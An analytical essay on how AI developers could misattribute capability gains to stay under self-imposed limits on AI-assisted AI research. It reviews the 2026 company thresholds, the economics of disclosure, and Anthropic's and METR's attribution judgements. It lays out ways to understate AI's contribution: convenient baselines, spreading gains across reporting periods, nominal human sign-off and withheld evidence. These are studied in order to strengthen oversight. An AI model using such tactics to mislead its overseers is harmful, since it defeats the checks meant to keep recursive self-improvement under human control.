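# Strategic Misattribution of Capability Gains Under Rules That Limit AI-Assisted AI Research

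## What a limit on AI-attributable gains measures, and what crossing it costs

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Under an attribution limit, the company that trains a system (the developer) takes on extra duties or has to stop once AI help accounts for more than a stated amount of the system's improvement. The developer reports what caused the improvement, and a regulator, outside auditor or internal evaluator (the overseer) judges the report. Under the limits that companies have adopted so far, the developer mostly judges itself.

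Rules that limit AI-attributable gains respond to a worry about recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors and each successor does that work faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that risks could arrive before anyone has defences ready and that people could lose oversight of the research. A rule-writer might therefore care about the cause of a gain as well as its size, because gains from AI research help produce further gains, while gains from buying chips continue only as long as the spending does.

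### How a model improves

A developer makes a model by repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Using more chips, or the same chips for more weeks, generally produces a stronger model. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, code, or exercises whose answers a program can check. Human ideas are better ways to arrange the network, choose the data or reward good answers. Engineers often measure an idea by how much compute it saves, and call the saving algorithmic efficiency.

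These inputs multiply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes Claude, includes an example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup".

AI help is the newest input, and it works through the other three. A model may write the code that keeps the chips busy, generate training exercises, run experiments overnight and suggest which to run next. IFP splits this work into software engineering and "research taste", which means choosing which experiments are worth trying, and finds clearer evidence of fast improvement in engineering. Any benefit from AI help appears as better use of the chips, better data or a good idea, and the finished model contains no record of which parts AI contributed.

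### What "caused by AI" compares

An AI-attributable gain is the part of an improvement that would not have occurred in the same period without AI help in the research. Measuring it means comparing what a developer achieved with what the same people would have achieved with the same chips and time but no AI help. The second outcome can't be observed. A drug trial uses a control group to estimate the equivalent outcome, but there is no copy of OpenAI that did its 2026 research without coding agents. Without AI help, the company might also have worked differently, by hiring more engineers or by skipping experiments that were worth running only because AI made the code easy to write.

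Rule-writers can't observe the world without AI, so they tend to use the speed of progress in some earlier period as the baseline instead. The two baselines can give very different results. Suppose progress is normally ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold, but AI help brings it back to ninefold. The year shows no gain over the earlier period, even though AI supplied a factor of three, which is half the year's progress on a log scale. Now suppose instead that the developer buys 27 times the compute, human ideas still triple efficiency, and AI contributes nothing. Progress is then 81-fold, equal to two normal years, with no AI-attributable gain.

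Even the speed of AI progress is in dispute. IFP compares Anthropic's own benchmarking, which puts its recent Mythos models on a new and higher trendline, with independent figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

### The limits companies have set themselves

Anthropic's threshold comes nearest to a true attribution limit. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic treats its "automated R&D" threshold as crossed in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", depends on attribution. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the baseline rate, and it must be "plausible" that automated research or engineering,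 rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year, so a ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold. To count as doubled, progress has to be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.

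The definition has changed twice this year. The February wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers pointed out could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in aggregate capabilities. That is a higher bar, because doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

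In July Anthropic settled the chip-shortage case. If overall progress is constant or slowing, the threshold is not crossed, even if the company estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic argues that a flat trend gives some reason to expect more of the same. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway growth, but it means an AI-attributable gain of almost any size can stay below the threshold if something else slows progress enough to offset it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording is also inconsistent. The summary of the test requires acceleration that "likely" relates to automation, while the detailed version requires only a "plausible" link. A developer close to the threshold would want to know which standard of proof applies.

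The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final determination. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Crossing the threshold has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and after a crossing it must get an outside review of any report too heavily redacted for the public to judge. Its own plan for this threshold also includes ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and its own precautions fall short of theirs. The tougher demands,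 such as proof that even malicious insiders could not do much more harm, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to them alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher limit, with a stricter consequence for crossing it. It has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. The framework then requires tighter security. Critical means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a model "causing" a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks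 in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The attribution problem arises entirely from the word "causing", for which OpenAI provides no test. A company with several times its 2024 compute would expect to beat its 2024 pace even without AI help. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee has oversight. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should make the decision. It also objects that OpenAI has never defined which mitigations would meet the Critical standard, so nobody can tell in advance what would end a halt.

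One recent case, though from cybersecurity rather than AI research, indicates how much crossing a limit could disrupt a developer's work. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It was also dealing with a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that its new monitoring consumed roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. Even a suspected crossing and a partial stop therefore led to what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier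 research", which gives developers a clear reason to avoid that situation.

The framework's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting it. There is also a way around part of the current version. When it came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one.

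Google DeepMind relies more on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. One set of levels covers machine-learning research. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the level with the strongest protections, Security Level 4, applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) also carries out safety case reviews, detailed analyses of how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before external launches and now also for large-scale internal use of models at the advanced research levels.

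An evaluator can test for a capability of that kind by giving the model the work to do, without knowing what caused last year's progress. But iTnews also quotes the company's concern about models that could speed up AI research "to potentially destabilising levels", and anyone who wants to show that this has happened must show that the models caused the speedup.

### Proposals to ban or pace AI-led improvement

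The strictest proposal, which also has the simplest test, is the condition "no AIs improving AIs" in *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for preventing anyone from building superintelligent AI for twenty years. Governments would enforce it as a ban on an activity, so crossing it would itself be a violation. Under a literal reading, an overseer only has to find that a machine did some of the improving, without estimating how much. But that reading also catches a researcher who lets a coding assistant fix a script. Any looser reading needs a cut-off, and the overseer would then have to measure how much the AI contributed.

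In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds the term vague and proposes a conditional version, in which policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for those activities. Past a threshold, incentives would push compute and talent towards spreading existing capabilities or towards research that makes further automation safer. IFP doesn't give a number for the thresholds or settle whether they should depend on speed or on the kind of capability under development. In the nearer term, it asks for guidelines from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, and a transparency law from Congress.

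*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. If a configuration is an arrangement of people and models, an overseer could draw a line between configurations without having to estimate AI-attributable gains. The line would depend heavily on whether the people in the arrangement are doing any real work.

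In September 2026, OpenAI proposed shared international measures of progress towards self-improvement, and human-oversight rules that would trigger immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to adopt them, and OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing or approval scheme. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

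### Legal status

The three company thresholds are voluntary, and the other limits are only proposals. No law in force in October 2026 appears to limit AI-attributable gains, and no such law is known to take effect before the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) names two legal requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. OpenAI addresses them in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal compute thresholds. An overseer can measure compute without knowing what caused a capability gain. Anthropic also handles the California act in separate compliance documents.

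A developer near one of these limits can still benefit from how it explains its progress, whether the limit is voluntary or some future statute makes it binding. Misattribution means crediting a gain to the wrong cause or period. It need not be deliberate, since honest error and wishful reading lead to the same wrong figure. A developer might credit extra compute, new data or human insight with a gain that AI help produced. It might rely on nominal sign-off, counting AI work as human because someone approved it who did not understand it or could not realistically have refused. An overseer adds up the gains in each reporting period and compares the total with the limit, so a developer might also spread one gain over several periods to keep each total within the limit.

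## Why uncertainty about the cause helps the developer

A developer near an attribution limit saves money if its AI-attributable gain looks small. Because the developer also makes most of the choices that determine how large the gain looks, it can benefit without lying.

### From the evidence to the default

The developer holds the evidence and decides which evidence exists. An ablation, which here means repeating a training run without its AI-written components, takes compute and staff time, and a company that never does one has no results to hand over when an overseer asks what those components contributed. Even a close outside review depends on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About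 Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

The same evidence can also support several defensible accounts. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Alternative analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny reports, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic had published 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

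People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, objects that this leaves out inference compute, which runs finished models. Every leading company has greatly increased its inference compute as well, and Anthropic's AI-assisted engineering and experiments depend on it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check. A developer could reasonably count that method as human insight.

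All three could be partly right, because the causes depend on each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes 100 points of progress in a normal year without AI help. Extra inference compute alone would have raised this to 110, and AI agents running on the old amount of compute would have raised it to 120. With both, the developer makes 200 points, because the agents can work day and night. Progress would fall by 90 without the agents and by 80 without the extra compute. The developer can truthfully report that 80 of its 100 extra points depended on compute and leave the reader to credit AI with the other 20, even though the AI-attributable gain is 90.

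The developer also gives the first account of what caused the gains. It picks the baseline years, the index and the order in which it lists the causes, and an overseer with only a few weeks will probably test that account instead of developing its own.

The burden of proof then determines which side benefits from the remaining doubt. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the pace, and the overseer must prove a crossing with 95% confidence. METR's 95% interval for the growth in scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the overseer would fail, even though the best estimate is only slightly below 2. If the interval kept the same proportions, the best estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower end was above 2. Between 2 and 2.5, the overseer couldn't prove a crossing, and a less precise measurement would widen that range. Even above it, the overseer would still have to prove that AI caused the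 speed-up. If the developer instead had to prove that it was under the limit, it would fail on the same interval, because 2.8 is above 2.

### What makes a false report unprofitable

Let crossing the limit cost the developer C, in delays and extra safeguards. A developer that knows it has crossed can admit it and bear C, or it can report falsely that it hasn't. The overseer catches a false report with probability p, and a caught developer bears C plus a fine F. Lying therefore costs p(C + F) on average, and it pays when this is less than C, which simplifies to:

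pF < (1 − p)C

The left side is the fine the developer expects to pay, and the right side is the cost it expects to avoid. The table uses C = $900 million, an invented figure.

| Chance of catching a false report (p) | Smallest fine that removes the profit from lying |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $8.1 billion |
| 0.25 | $2.7 billion |
| 0.5 | $900 million |
| 0.9 | $100 million |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the necessary fine to a ninth, so better detection can replace very large fines. Such fines may be unavailable or add little deterrence. California's act caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, and if a $2 billion fine would bankrupt a company, an $8 billion fine would deter it little more.

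If there is no fine, the developer is better off lying at any p below 1, because even if it is caught, it is no worse off than if it had told the truth. The companies' voluntary policies create roughly this situation, except that a company caught lying would also lose some of its reputation.

In the model, uncertainty about the cause lowers p, the probability that the overseer can prove a false report false. An overseer that audits every report still has a p of only 0.1 if it can prove just one in ten false reports false. Spending more on audits won't help much unless the auditors can find evidence that distinguishes between causes.

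Large fines also hurt honest developers. If an overseer wrongly judges 1% of true reports to be false, a developer that always tells the truth loses an average of $90 million per report when the fine is $8.1 billion, and $18 million when it is $900 million. It might reasonably respond by avoiding measurements that an overseer could later use against it.

In the model so far, the developer knows whether it has crossed. Now suppose it thinks the chance is only 50%. If it denies crossing, the risk of a penalty is half as large, so at p = 0.5 the fine needed to deter a denial rises from $900 million to $2.7 billion. But it seems harsh to fine a company billions for guessing wrong when the odds were even. Regulators could instead ask for a range and an explanation of the doubt, and fine only developers that claimed more certainty than they had.

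### When silence is bad news

In 1981 two economists showed that a decision-maker can sometimes get the truth out of a better-informed party by being suspicious. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it reveals the true number.

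Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may hide facts but not misstate them, and gives a firm facing its regulator as another example. In the proof, no seller accepts a rating below its true quality, because any seller can reveal everything. A buyer who reasons correctly also rates quality correctly on average, so if no rating is too low, none can be too high.

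Under an attribution limit, this means a developer able to prove that AI caused at most 30% of its improvement would do so. An overseer would read "at most 60%" as 60% and a refusal to answer as 100%.

Milgrom's result depends on strong assumptions. He points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where nobody can check how many facts the seller has, but doesn't pursue it. An overseer judging a capability gain faces that harder case, since it can't easily tell whether the developer ran four analyses and reported only one.

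Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, much like an auditor with eleven weeks. The salesman reports the most favourable facts. The buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported, but to do this he has to know how many facts are missing.

The developer may also not know how much AI contributed to a capability gain. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR agrees that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

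Economists have studied why firms stay silent in such cases. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce their firm's earnings. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose only news that is good enough, and in one version investors don't know whether the manager is informed.

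A simple example shows how much this doubt protects the developer. Suppose that AI's share of the improvement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that half of all developers can prove their figure. The overseer can't tell which developers these are, so it assumes that every silent developer has the average share among silent developers. Developers that can prove a figure below about 59% will disclose it, and the rest will stay silent alongside those that don't know their figure. The overseer will then assume a share of about 59% for every silent developer, even one that knows its true share is 95%.

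If h is the fraction of developers with a provable figure, the overseer treats silence as a figure of (1 − √(1 − h))/h. This is only 76% at h = 0.9 and 91% at h = 0.99. So a developer that knows the answer benefits a lot from even a little doubt about whether it knows.

Protecting trade secrets is the other honest reason for silence. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye 1986) develops a theory of why managers disclose selectively when revealing some of what they know would cost the firm money. McCandlish gave a similar reason for the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. Both concerns would apply whether Anthropic was far below a limit or well past it, so an overseer can't infer much from a redaction. But Anthropic did show METR the evidence. These concerns justify keeping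 information from the public and competitors, but they are much weaker reasons for refusing an overseer who has promised confidentiality, so it would be fair to hold such a refusal against a developer.

The overseer must also be free to act on its suspicion. If it has to prove that a developer crossed the limit and can't count silence as evidence, the developer loses nothing by staying silent. Even a developer with a low figure then has little reason to prove it.

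Grossman has a second solution for cases where quality is hard to check. The seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will distrust a seller that offers less than full cover. A developer that credits its gain to a one-off purchase of chips could similarly agree in advance to take on the duties of a crossing if its fast pace continues after its compute stops growing. The comparison is loose, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, while AI progress depends on much more than whether the developer was honest about the cause of last year's gain.

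### When the developer can fake the figure

Grossman and Milgrom rule out lying, but *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a contract in which one party can misrepresent its uncertain income at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents falsification has the same terms for all low incomes. At higher incomes the terms change with income, but by less than a dollar for each extra dollar, which leaves less to gain from a false figure.

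An attribution limit with a single cut-off can make a small understatement very valuable. If the duties cost $900 million and apply only at twice the baseline pace or above, lowering the estimate from 2 to 1.99 can save the developer the full amount. If the duties instead grew steadily between 1.5 and 2.5 times the baseline pace, the same change would save $9 million, and the developer might have to spend more than that to make a false figure convincing.

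Some methods of faking are much harder than others. Inventing experiment logs takes the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might talk. Choosing a convenient baseline year takes almost no effort and may not count as falsification at all. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract may involve some falsification, because preventing all of it can cost more than it is worth. A rule-writer might accept small errors near the limit for the same reason, and spend the money on catching large ones.

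### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role

Other audiences reward the opposite claim. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a survey of disclosure, opens with an investor at a new share offering watching a company's officers demonstrate their impressive technology. An obvious way for an AI company to impress such an investor is to show that its technology already does the company's own work. That would also appeal to customers for coding tools and to recruits who want to work with the best models.

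The stakes can be very large. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its November 2026 share offering. Anthropic had also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold, according to Hyperdimensional.

The best-known claims of this kind are about how much code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic claimed in 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its main codebase.

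Neither number measures a gain attributable to AI. Both cover the whole company, including products that have little to do with training models. They also count code that people would have written anyway, only more slowly, and code that would not have been worth writing without an AI assistant.

Even when AI does a high share of the coding, it may save only a modest amount of time. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, AI takes over 80% of that, and checking the AI's work takes no time. She saves 32% of her week and works about 1.5 times as fast. If checking uses up half of the time saved, she works about 1.2 times as fast. Someone who took the 80% to mean 80% of all her work would expect a fivefold speed-up.

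Code shares can also make AI's role look too small. A model might suggest an idea that takes twenty lines to write and doubles training efficiency, and those lines would barely change the percentage. At present, though, AI seems better at writing code than at research. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research, and didn't change course when an approach had clearly failed.

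A company could tell investors that AI writes most of its code and tell its overseer that human insight produced the gain, and both statements could be true. An overseer should read both and ask the company to reconcile them. Some contradictions will disappear once everyone knows what each number measures, but checking the rest takes very little effort and raises the chance of catching a false report.

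The desire to impress investors could also make a developer more willing to admit a crossing. If admitting it would bring in $300 million from investors, crossing would effectively cost $600 million instead of $900 million, and at p = 0.1 the necessary fine would fall from $8.1 billion to $5.4 billion. But this works only if investors and the overseer see the same figure. A developer that can give them different figures doesn't have this reason to be candid with the overseer.

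### Telling a lie from a hopeful reading or a mistake

An overseer often can't tell from the report alone whether a wrong attribution was deliberate, wishful thinking or a plain error, and so has to look at how the developer produced the figure.

Honest errors should hurt the developer about as often as they help it, so over several reports some should overstate AI's role and others should understate it. The developer should also correct both kinds equally quickly. With wishful reading, staff make doubtful choices in favour of the convenient answer, but they believe that answer, and their private messages match the report. One test for wishful reading is to give the same data to analysts who don't know where the limit is and see whether they make the same choices.

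The best evidence of deliberate misreporting is a private estimate that differs from the reported one, especially if someone changed the method after seeing an inconvenient result. METR reviewed both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic ought to explain the difference, but the difference doesn't establish intent to mislead, because careless summarising or a decision to protect secrets could also have caused it.

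Staff surveys can be very wrong even when people answer honestly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well do better, but people may still judge their own speed badly. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. These flaws in method don't show an intention to deceive.

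Anthropic's later informal polls overstated the productivity gains from AI, an error that would hurt a company trying to stay under a limit. Employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. Still, employees who were simply giving the answer that kept the company below its threshold would be unlikely to report such a large gain.

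Under a rule that fines only deliberate misreporting, the overseer must prove intent. Suppose it can show that half of all false reports are wrong, and can prove intent in one in five of those. The developer still bears C whenever the overseer corrects its figure, but it pays the fine for only one false report in ten. If C is $900 million, the fine must be at least $4.5 billion to deter misreporting, compared with $900 million if the overseer could fine every report it showed to be false. The overseer can avoid part of this problem by correcting the figure and applying the limit without deciding why the figure was wrong, and by investigating intent only when it wants to impose a fine.

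## How developers judged their own gains in 2026, and what outside review found

Anthropic has left an unusually detailed record of its judgements about how much AI contributed to its progress. In February 2026 it argued that its best model posed very little risk of automating research. Two months later it saw capabilities jump above trend and attributed the jump to causes other than AI. On November 10 it told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires the pace of progress to double and AI to be plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR reviewed some of the judgements made between February and November and had access to evidence that was not public.

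### February: a survey of 16 people

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any domain. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence: internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

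The survey covered 16 people. Five first gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with them. This was reasonable, since they may have misread the question, but people who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too. If nobody went back to them, the follow-up could only increase the number of "unlikely" answers, which could bias the survey towards the convenient result without anyone intending it. The sample was also very small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said "unlikely" straight away, up to about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

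METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its larger objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. For an attribution limit, that omission matters more than the sample size, because asking staff whether a model could do research on its own won't show whether they now finish a month of experiments in two weeks.

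METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It based its conclusion on evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key domain. METR published two versions of the review on May 8, one covering the report as it first received it and the other covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. By then Anthropic had a much more capable model, so the review gave overseers an assessment of the evidence for a system the company had already surpassed.

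### April: a jump credited to other causes

Staff began using the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, widely on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a larger jump in capabilities than in most earlier releases. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, the trend steepened by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. Most of that range is above 2, so the pace alone could not keep the company under its threshold, and the result depended on what had caused the gains. Anthropic concluded that they were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D", but said it was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any prior model.

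Anthropic had interviewed the researchers involved. It admitted that its most direct evidence was also the hardest to substantiate publicly, so outsiders could not check the claim itself, though they can check whether the timing fits. Most of the AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models, since Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Anthropic's code statistics also indicate that staff got much less out of AI in late 2025 than a few months later. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion in a mid-2026 note, puts the amount of code per person at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

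*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, after its own investigation later in the year, also thought factors other than AI had probably played the larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's April attribution therefore looks reasonable, although Anthropic published too little at the time for anyone to confirm it.

The other cause could be a bigger training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus line, but found no reliable estimate of the compute. If size caused the jump, progress might slow again with later models. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

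Anthropic also argued that the speed-up was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". People do keep control of the direction if they choose the experiments, but that doesn't limit how fast they can go. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, quotes an Anthropic researcher who said colleagues were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A team that can quickly test ten ideas doesn't need to be as good at picking the best one, so fast execution makes up for some missing judgement.

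The card's examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers have a similar weakness as evidence. They are relevant to whether the model could replace those people, which is the other way to cross Anthropic's threshold, but an assistant with obvious flaws could still double the pace of people who catch its mistakes.

### Four times the output, less than twice the pace

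In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey said AI had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic wrote that it took the uplift seriously and that the uplift matched its own experience, but it put the acceleration attributable to AI "well short" of a doubling.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without them. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that the models were that useful. It therefore suspected that the figure overstated AI's contribution, whereas a developer near a limit would want to understate it.

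Kwa estimates the gain from code instead of from opinions. He starts with a standard production function from economics, in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else she does:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and stresses that he is very unsure about it. At that value, if code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, researcher output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

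The formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other research work, so Kwa also tries different ones. If neither can easily replace the other, researchers will spend less time coding once it becomes fast, and an eightfold rise in code implies that AI made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. If they replace each other easily, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and the same rise implies that each hour became only about four times as productive. In both cases his estimate of researcher output stays between about 2.75 and 3.1. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code.

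When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on researcher output raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, 2.8 times the researcher output gives about 1.8 times the pace. The table applies the same method to the two earlier quarters.

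| Quarter | Code per person, against 2021–2024 | Implied researcher output | Implied overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Q2 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |

The late-2025 figure again supports Anthropic's view that AI had not doubled the pace of the research behind Mythos Preview. By spring, the pace was much closer to doubling. Under these assumptions, it doubles when code per person reaches about 12 times the old level, and in Kwa's simple extrapolation, code per person passes 10 times that level by the end of June.

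All of these figures could be too high. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added code that was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate of researcher output for the second quarter to about 2. Some new code is also barely useful, and people may write more of it just because it has become fun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as productive, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

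The formula also makes it harder to reconcile Anthropic's two April statements. If researchers were four times as productive, the overall pace would be about 2.1 times as fast, slightly above the threshold. For a fourfold gain to make the pace only 1.5 times as fast, the exponent on researcher output would have to be about 0.3 instead of 0.55. Staff may also have meant something narrower by "output", such as the amount of code they wrote. Kwa notes that Anthropic's method for estimating the overall speed-up isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the estimated pace depends on it.

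### August: 1.97 and "less than a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was giving AI more credit. Its new Risk Report covered models up to July 15, and Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe AI had doubled its speed. It was less confident in that judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered improvements.

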